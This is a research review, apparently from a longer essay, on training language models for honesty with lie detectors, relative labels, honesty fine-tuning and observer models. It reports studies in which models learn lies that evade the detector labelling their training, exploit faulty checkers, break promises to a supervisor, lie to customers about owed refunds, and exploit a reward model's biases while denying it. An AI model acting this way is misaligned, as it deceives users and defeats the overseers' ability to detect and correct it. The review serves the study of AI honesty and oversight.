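A lie detector's mistakes matter more when its outputs are used in training, because the model can change its answers in response. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector to choose which answers received careful review, trained models on the resulting preferences, and measured how often they lied afterwards.

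Unlike Dietz's proposal, this method needs some known lies to train the detector. Experiments with it are still the best evidence on his question, because they measure the honesty of models trained on an imperfect honesty label and vary how often the label is wrong. The work closest to his proposal, on opposite prompts and weak teachers, trained whole models on relative labels but did not measure lying.

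### How the detector shapes the labels

The experiments use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations written by commercial language models. Each has a prompt containing several facts, a question that touches on a sensitive one, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The false reply is close to a lie in the sense used here because the prompt supplies the fact, but the researchers did not check what the model believed.

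Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, using the true labels. They then applied it to another 58,500 pairs of replies, with two simulated reviewers. The careful reviewer recognises lies and strongly prefers the truth, while the cheap one can't recognise lies and tends to prefer them, as a customer might prefer an assistant that falsely claims to have solved their problem. Cundy says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that careful review of one long coding session could cost thousands of dollars.

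The detector sends the answers it flags to the careful reviewer and the rest to the cheap one. An honest answer scores 1, a flagged lie −1 and a missed lie 2. Under the standard formula for comparisons, a missed lie is preferred to an honest answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time. The detector affects training only through the labels that result from these comparisons.

Cundy and Gleave also calculated when a detector is worth having. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. Training and using it takes about 18,000 careful reviews, and lies then score −0.4 on average. If the same number of reviews were spread at random, lies would average about 1.5, which is higher than honest answers score.

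### Honesty by sensitivity

A detector's sensitivity is the share of lies it flags. Cundy and Gleave varied sensitivity by moving the detector's cut-off, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. When the detector flagged less than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. When the detector flagged more than roughly 80%, the model was mostly honest.

The table gives the lie rates of several models, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO used the same labels as GRPO.

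| Training method | Detector's sensitivity | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a sensitive detector, training thus made the model more honest than it had been. The failures are more surprising than they look. At a sensitivity of 65%, a lie wins

0.65 × 12% + 0.35 × 73% = 33%

of its comparisons with honest answers. The labels favour honesty by two to one, yet GRPO produced a model that nearly always lied. A label that favours honesty on average, which is all that Dietz's relative label offers, therefore doesn't guarantee an honest model.

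The lies labelled as the better answer are mostly those the detector misses, and a reward model that learns this pattern will score such lies above honest answers. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more exact information about how each answer had scored, it learned the pattern better, and the detector had to be more sensitive to keep the trained model honest.

### DPO, GRPO and the drift penalty

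GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning the model learns from answers it writes during training, several to each question. DPO, as used here, learns from a fixed set of answers. DPO's lie rate rose gradually as sensitivity fell, but stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO, which trains on only one pair per question, learns roughly how often lies are preferred but not which lies are preferred. DPO also tends to learn less from preferences, though they say the usual difference is much smaller than this one.

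With GRPO and a detector sensitivity of about 68%, a weak penalty for drifting from the original model led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and the lie rate fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty had a much smaller effect at 91% sensitivity, and no clear effect with DPO. It can preserve honesty only if the original model is mostly honest. In the shop, a strong penalty would also preserve the assistant's existing lies.

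After GRPO training, the detector used to label the training data missed nearly all the remaining lies. But many lies from the model trained with the detector at 57% sensitivity still scored well above typical honest answers, so a lower cut-off could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

### What changed with model size

In July 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The same penalty lets some models drift further than others, so they adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence from the starting model near 0.15. They used an on-policy method similar to GRPO and did not test DPO.

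Their judge was stricter than the earlier study's and also counted misleading omissions, so their figures include deception other than lying. It rated 30.0% of the original 8B model's answers as deceptive, while the earlier judge rated 23.5% as deceptive. They report undetected deception, the share of all answers that are deceptive and pass a detector with one fixed cut-off.

At a training sensitivity of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. For Llama, the decline with model size was robust only at sensitivities of 80% or more. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99%, and there was no significant trend at 70% or below.

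Model size had two opposing effects. At sensitivities up to 80%, larger reward models were better at identifying and rewarding undetected deception. But larger models were also less deceptive before this training. The judge rated about 80% of the smallest models' original answers as deceptive and under 20% of the largest models', though some of the small models' errors were probably honest mistakes. The limit on drift kept each model near its starting point. Across most of the experiments, the starting model's deception and the reward model's preference for deception had similarly large effects on the result. Part of the improvement with size therefore comes from a more honest starting model, and might not occur in a large model that starts out dishonest.

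Deception also changed more gradually with sensitivity than it did in the 2025 study. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is mostly because they controlled drift differently and trained the reward model for half as long. So the threshold of about 80% depends on the training set-up.

A detector trained on one kind of answer often raised false alarms on another. At high sensitivity, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the 8B model's own honest answers. But false alarms did surprisingly little damage to training. One variant of the method saves work by penalising every flagged answer without review. Even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers, this variant produced about as much undetected deception as the original method. Cundy and Gleave had seen deception rise again at very high sensitivity in an early test of the variant, but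 the larger study did not reproduce this.

The sensitivity figures come mostly from answers written to be deceptive. At its working cut-off, the detector flagged only 9% of the deceptive answers that the 8B model gave without being told to deceive, and 2% of the 70B model's. Many of these answers misled through omission or vague wording, so they may not be lies. Still, a trainer who measures a sensitivity of 90% on instructed lies can't assume that the detector will catch even half of the uninstructed ones.

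### Errors that grow during training

The theorems on noisy labels fix the mix of answers in advance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, give a similar result for reinforcement learning. If the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they multiply the learning signal by

1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

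A lie detector that misses 20% of lies and flags 10% of honest answers would keep 70% of the training signal, so the model would still learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

A real detector's errors also depend on features of the answer, which the model controls. For example, an assistant's answers might be 80% honest, 16% lies that the detector catches and 4% lies that it misses, scored as in DolusChat. With a drift penalty of weight β, the best model again reweights the original probabilities, this time multiplying each by a factor proportional to e^(score/β).

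| β | Honest | Caught lies | Missed lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 | 86% | 2% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.3% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 27% | under 0.01% | 73% | under 0.01% |

Every row uses the same detector. Training with a strong penalty removes most of the lies it catches and makes the model more honest overall, but with a weaker penalty the model increasingly tells lies the detector misses. A trainer who looked only at the detector's flags would see them disappear and might conclude that the model had stopped lying.

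With fixed data, the detector has caught 80% of the recorded lies, and lies win 24% of comparisons throughout training. The noise theorems therefore describe a scorer fitted to these data, but not what happens when a model then writes new answers to get high scores from it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared two kinds of checker error on arithmetic problems whose true answers they could compute. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled.

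Other checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 86% under a correct checker, but stalled at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". A correct solution can easily begin with "Certainly", whereas "python" led the model to write code and invent its output. The damage depended on how often the model already used the rewarded feature and how much reward the feature added. The checker's initial error rate did not predict it.

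Errors don't always grow. In one programming study in the survey, faulty tests raised the training score by 8 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and the errors did not spread over 800 steps. If a model can't find or reproduce what triggers an error, the error behaves much like noise. Most of the survey's evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. It is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular threshold for honesty.

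### The same problem with relative labels

The assistant can't manipulate a relative label, because the label is fixed before the assistant answers. But the trainer needs a scorer to turn the label into a useful reward, and the scorer's errors depend on the answer.

Shortcuts that conflict with honesty are more dangerous than those that don't. Some do little harm. If the scorer penalises "great choice", for example, an honest answer without the phrase still scores highest.

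The sales hint in the earlier example cuts the share of one-sentence answers from 90% to 50%. If it does so for lies and honest answers alike, the best scorer gives a one-sentence answer 2.20 points more than a longer one, and an honest answer 1.35 points more than a lie. When an honest account of the pump needs several sentences, the short lie "no known faults" therefore scores 0.85 points higher. With equal weight on the score and the drift penalty, on-policy training would raise the lie rate on such questions from 10% to 21%. With half the weight on the penalty, the rate would rise to 38%, and with a quarter of the weight, to 77%. On questions where one honest sentence is enough, the same training would reduce lying.

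DPO looks safer because it trains on fixed pairs, so the assistant can't search for new answers that exploit the scorer. But its good results on DolusChat may not carry over to relative labels, because they come from pairs in which one answer was always honest and the other always a lie. Two thirds of the shop's pairs are ties, and DPO could train the assistant to be brief using all of them.

A scorer trained on relative labels has one advantage over a detector trained on known lies, which is that new labels take almost no effort to produce. The trainer could stop at intervals, build new pairs with the partly trained assistant and fit a new scorer, though nobody has tested this for honesty training. Once the assistant writes short answers both with and without the hint, brevity no longer predicts the label in the new pairs.

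In the arithmetic experiments, switching to a perfect checker every ten steps kept training from stalling, although it was still slower. Preventing collapse required switching to the checker every second step. New relative labels would be far weaker than a perfect checker, and they become less informative as training closes the gap between the two lie rates.

### Models that learn to please the grader

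A model might also learn to work out which answers the grader rewards and give those. It would then be honest whenever it believed honesty was being rewarded, and its training scores would not distinguish it from a model that was honest for other reasons.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and did not show any model acting on them.

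The researchers then gave each copy a coding task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. A broken promise is a lie only if the model meant to break it when making it, and some of the written reasoning shows that it did.

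A separate test on coding style measured how much the open model gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's supposed preference. Switching that preference changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points, and changed the behaviour of a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests by 86 points. Training on a reward that a model can exploit may therefore strengthen a general habit of pleasing the grader.

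The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the result holds more widely, an honesty scorer could teach the shop's assistant when honesty earns a reward instead of making it honest in general. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training examples may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on those too. Their method could serve as a check on a model trained with relative labels. The trainer would teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the scorer rewards, then compare how often they break promises. The trainer can see broken promises without knowing which of the copies' other answers are lies.

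## Fine-tuning on written-out honest answers

A scorer can only rank answers the assistant has already written. Without a scorer, a trainer can write an honest answer and fine-tune the assistant on it. Suppose the system prompt contains an instruction to hide the pump fault, and a customer asks the shop's assistant whether the assistant has any instructions that could harm buyers. The trainer wrote the instruction, so they know an honest answer has to disclose it and don't need to detect a lie.

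A model fine-tuned on written-out honest answers might also become more honest in cases where nobody has told it to deceive and nobody knows the truth. Because relative labels are noisy, they would be worth using only if they improved honesty in those cases more than this fine-tuning does.

### Admitting to deceptive instructions

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Rowan Wang and others. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Wang and colleagues compared methods on 32 test models that were dishonest in different ways. Fine-tuning on generic honesty data worked best, raising the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. The models could also classify their own statements as lies or honest answers, with an AUC of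 0.82 to 0.88.

"Generic" means that the training data are unrelated to the lies in the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data and describes two kinds of conversation. In the first, a system prompt gives the assistant deceptive goals, for example telling a car-repair adviser to play down grinding brakes, and the assistant discloses them when the user asks about such goals. In the second, the assistant deceives the user as instructed, then admits it when the user asks whether the answer was honest.

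Training may not account for the whole rise to 65%. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the recipe also includes a system prompt that describes an honest persona.

### Ordinary chat data as a control

Casademunt and colleagues wanted to study dishonesty that no researcher had built into a model. They chose two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored topics and used an uncensored model to compile over 1,500 relevant facts. Another model rated each answer for accuracy and completeness, and checked which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted. The table gives the results of honesty fine-tuning, in per cent.

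| Measure | Qwen3 32B, before | Qwen3 32B, after | Qwen3-VL 8B, before | Qwen3-VL 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 40.2 |
| Facts mentioned | 44.9 | 55.4 | 14.1 | 52.3 |
| Answers contradicting at least one fact | 36.6 | 32.9 | 45.4 | 37.0 |

The training data did not mention the censored topics, so the models must already have known the additional facts. But the scores rose largely because the models said more. The share of answers with a false statement fell much less than the scores rose, although longer answers also have more chances to include one. Before training, the smaller model contradicted 44% of the facts more often than it stated them correctly, over ten answers to each question. After training, this fell to 20%.

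As a control, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday questions and answers not designed to teach honesty. This also made the models more truthful, but less than the honesty data did. The gain disappeared when they trained on answers to the same questions rewritten by DeepSeek, another censored model.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest several explanations. Any fine-tuning might undo some of the censorship training, or practice in following instructions might encourage honesty. The original answers also came from a Western model and might have passed on its values. Prompting had a similar effect without any training. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt was one of the best methods, but random chat examples also helped considerably.

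The same side effects could be mistaken for an effect of relative labels. To rule this out, a trainer could fine-tune a second copy of the shop's assistant on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels. This keeps the writer, the topics and the amount of training the same. If the lie rate fell from 20% to 14% with relative labels and to 16% with random ones, the relative labels would account for only two of the six percentage points. Honesty fine-tuning needs an equally close control, in which the same writer answers similar questions without confessing to anything.

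The study also includes a small test of relative labels. Like the builders of earlier lie probes, Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on 306 pairs of identical replies placed under opposite instructions, then applied it to the censored answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, was 71% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one, so something it had learned carried over to falsehoods the model had not been instructed to tell. But on the larger model it also wrongly flagged 43% of the truthful answers as untruthful, and the researchers had used labelled answers to choose the best wording and layer.

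### Selecting dialogues by their outcome

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that closely resembles the shop. An AI agent handles a customer's request, such as one for a refund the company owes them. In one condition, the prompt tells the agent to resolve the request accurately. In another, a private note says that the company is under pressure to reduce cash refunds and that the agent should avoid issuing one, but it does not tell the agent to lie.

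These prompts serve as the honest-leaning and lie-leaning inputs, and the study measured how often agents made false claims under each. The table averages the results over customers with high, medium and low trust in the agent.

| Model | Accurate-service prompt | Pressure prompt | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 36.2% | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 12 |
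| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A relative label built from these prompts would therefore carry much more information than the shop's label for DeepSeek, but no information for GPT-5.5. An agent under pressure pushes store credit whether or not it lies about the refund, so a scorer could also learn a shortcut, penalising the push for store credit rather than the lie.

The researchers then tried to reduce lying in Llama 3.1 8B. They had it conduct many dialogues and fine-tuned it on those in which the customer received what the company owed, rather than on honest answers written for it. On new cases, the share of dialogues with a false claim fell from 51% to 40%, with a 95% interval for the change of −18 to −3 points. DPO with the same criterion lowered the rate by 5 points, but the interval included zero. In a smaller run on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate fell from 21% to 18% with fine-tuning and to 17%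 with DPO. The intervals for those changes ran from about −20 to about +13 points, so it is unclear whether the training had any effect.

The Llama result is encouraging for relative labels because nobody had checked the selected dialogues for lies. An agent that pays the refund has less reason to lie about it. When the researchers instead selected dialogues that a judge had marked as free of lies, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%, and the interval for the change included zero. The intervals for the two criteria overlap, so the outcome label may not be better than the judge's. The outcome label also differs from Dietz's because it depends on what the agent did, and someone has to know what the company owed.

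Training on dialogues selected by the judge's labels also made the lies the model told without pressure more successful, whichever label was selected. These lies succeeded 41% of the time before training, 77% after training on dialogues with lies, and 76% after training on dialogues without them. Someone who ran only one of these experiments could easily have attributed the increase to the label.

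### A persona that reviews the answer

Dietz and colleagues' "honest persona" is an adapter that stays off while the assistant writes, so it doesn't change the assistant's answers. It then reviews each answer and marks it as a pass or a fail.

The training data come from pairs of prompts much like those in Dietz's original proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task, such as commenting on a user's essay, and two system prompts. One is neutral, and the other encourages a fault, for instance by telling the assistant not to upset the user. The assistant answers under each prompt, and Claude writes the review that the persona should give of each answer. Claude can compare the two answers and knows which prompt produced each. Dietz and colleagues gave it this information so that the persona would not become an evaluation simulator of someone who saw only the answer. The pair therefore helps a judge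 label each answer, whereas in the original proposal it would supply the label directly.

They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's invented biases, such as one toward irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model, without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
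| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The persona reached the same average when its training included no examples of exploiting rewards. It was poor at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a statistic without representing it as false, which would be an honest mistake, so the model would have no lie to report.

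They interpret the 96% as evidence that the persona draws on knowledge hidden in the model, but later experiments by a member of the team weaken that interpretation. Training an ordinary Llama model, which had never learned the invented preferences, gave equally good results, so the trained reviewer may mostly recognise suspicious answers from their text. An ordinary follow-up question from the user worked at least as well as the persona and needed less training. Leaving out the written review made no consistent difference. The test model's reviews did show some self-knowledge, mentioning "reward" in 10.8% of cases compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model, but a high score did not require that knowledge.

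A persona that only reviews answers cannot stop the assistant from lying. But Casademunt and colleagues converted the reviews into answers to the question "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?" and fine-tuned the assistant itself on them. They chose this dataset for their main results over the other honesty datasets they tried.

### An observer that predicts the assistant

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also separates the assistant from the role that reports on it, but trains the reporting role without examples of lying. This "observer" shares its weights with the assistant, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of its training questions ask what the assistant will do. To get the answers, the researchers sample five of the assistant's responses to a prompt and have another model write questions about them. For the other half, they secretly instruct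 the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the resulting behaviour. As with a relative label, the researchers know the trait because they gave the instruction that produced it.

They tested the observer on lying, sycophancy, cheating on programming tasks and other behaviour that was not in its training data. The table gives the average AUC on five tests.

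| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after honesty fine-tuning | 0.864 |
| Different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

Adding the honest-persona prompt to honesty fine-tuning raised its score to 0.884. Two larger models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. That suggestion seems to conflict with the later honest-persona experiments, in which a model that had never learned the hidden behaviour did equally well. However, both larger models also did worse than the outside model that only read the transcript, so something other than lacking the assistant's weights may have held them back.

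Training the observer also changed the assistant. The AUC for the assistant's answers to direct questions about its behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the researchers could not determine why. The AUC measures how well these answers reveal misconduct, not how often the assistant lies. The researchers advise against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports because it could learn to evade the observer, much as models learned to evade the lie detectors that labelled their training data.

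### How the studies establish what a model believes

A drop in false answers is a drop in lying only if the model represents those answers as false. Ren and colleagues asked models a neutral question before applying pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Without the neutral question, the greater accuracy could have looked like greater honesty.

KnownLieBench comes closest to checking what the model believes in the situation it tests. Before each dialogue, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and says what the company owes, with no customer present and nothing at stake. Only cases that it gets right count towards the lie rate. This check covers the refund, but not a fee or deadline that the agent invents. In about a third of the dialogues with a lie under pressure, the agent still mentioned the option that the company owed. Leaving out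 those lies lowers the average rate across 15 models from 22% to 15%.

The evidence on the censored models is less direct. A model that states a fact correctly in one answer out of ten may know it and usually hide it, or may be unsure. If it considers the false version more likely, its usual answer is an honest mistake under Friedl and colleagues' definition. Better evidence comes from showing the model its own answers as if another model had written them. In this test, the larger Qwen model flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones, so it apparently recognised most of its falsehoods.

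One of the observer's tests counts an answer as a lie if the model answers a harmless science question differently when the prompt adds a dangerous context. The change shows that the context affected the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model still believed its first answer. A prompt can also change what a model believes, as Smith and colleagues argued about Gemini claiming to be Qwen, though it seems less likely to change a belief about a chemistry fact than one about the model's own name.

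Training a model to lie may also change what it believes, so Cooney and colleagues built 13 new test models whose written reasoning shows their hidden beliefs. Training may also have changed the beliefs of any of the 32 models in the Anthropic study that learned their false claims that way.

To test relative labels, a researcher would need to check the model's beliefs both before and after training. Otherwise the shop's assistant could appear to have stopped lying when it had only started to believe that the pump works. In the Llama experiments on KnownLieBench, the share of knowledge questions answered correctly stayed between 67% and 73% after training, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop in lying. The same set-up could test relative labels directly, with the accurate-service and pressure prompts as the pair.

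### The supervision each method needs

| Method | What the trainer supplies | What the training is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Written honest answers | Orders to deceive, and answers that disclose them | The assistant's answers |
| Selection by outcome | The correct outcome of each case | The assistant's answers |
| Honest persona | Paired prompts, and a judge's verdict on each answer | A separate review |
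| Observer | Samples of the assistant's behaviour, and questions about them | A separate report |
| Relative labels | Paired inputs, and which is more likely to draw an honest answer | The assistant's answers |

Relative labels need the least knowledge about individual answers, but they may not take less work overall. At the shop's gap, it takes about 25 of them to replace one known label. That can still be less work if a person would otherwise have to investigate every answer. But a language model can write large numbers of honest answers to an order to deceive, because the order contains what the answer must disclose. Casademunt and colleagues used at most 5,000 examples from each dataset in their comparison. The shop would need about 125,000 relative labels to match 5,000 examples, though the 25-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide here because it applies to training a scorer.

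A clearer advantage of relative labels is that they can cover more situations. Written confessions deal with deception that the trainer ordered, and a model that learns to disclose those orders may still lie to make a sale. Research on lie detectors gives some reason for concern. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies and found that they barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of lies. A trainer with relative labels could train on the sales conversations themselves, including those about machines whose faults nobody has yet investigated. However, honesty fine-tuning can also affect topics absent from its training data, as it did in the censored Qwen models. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same lies.
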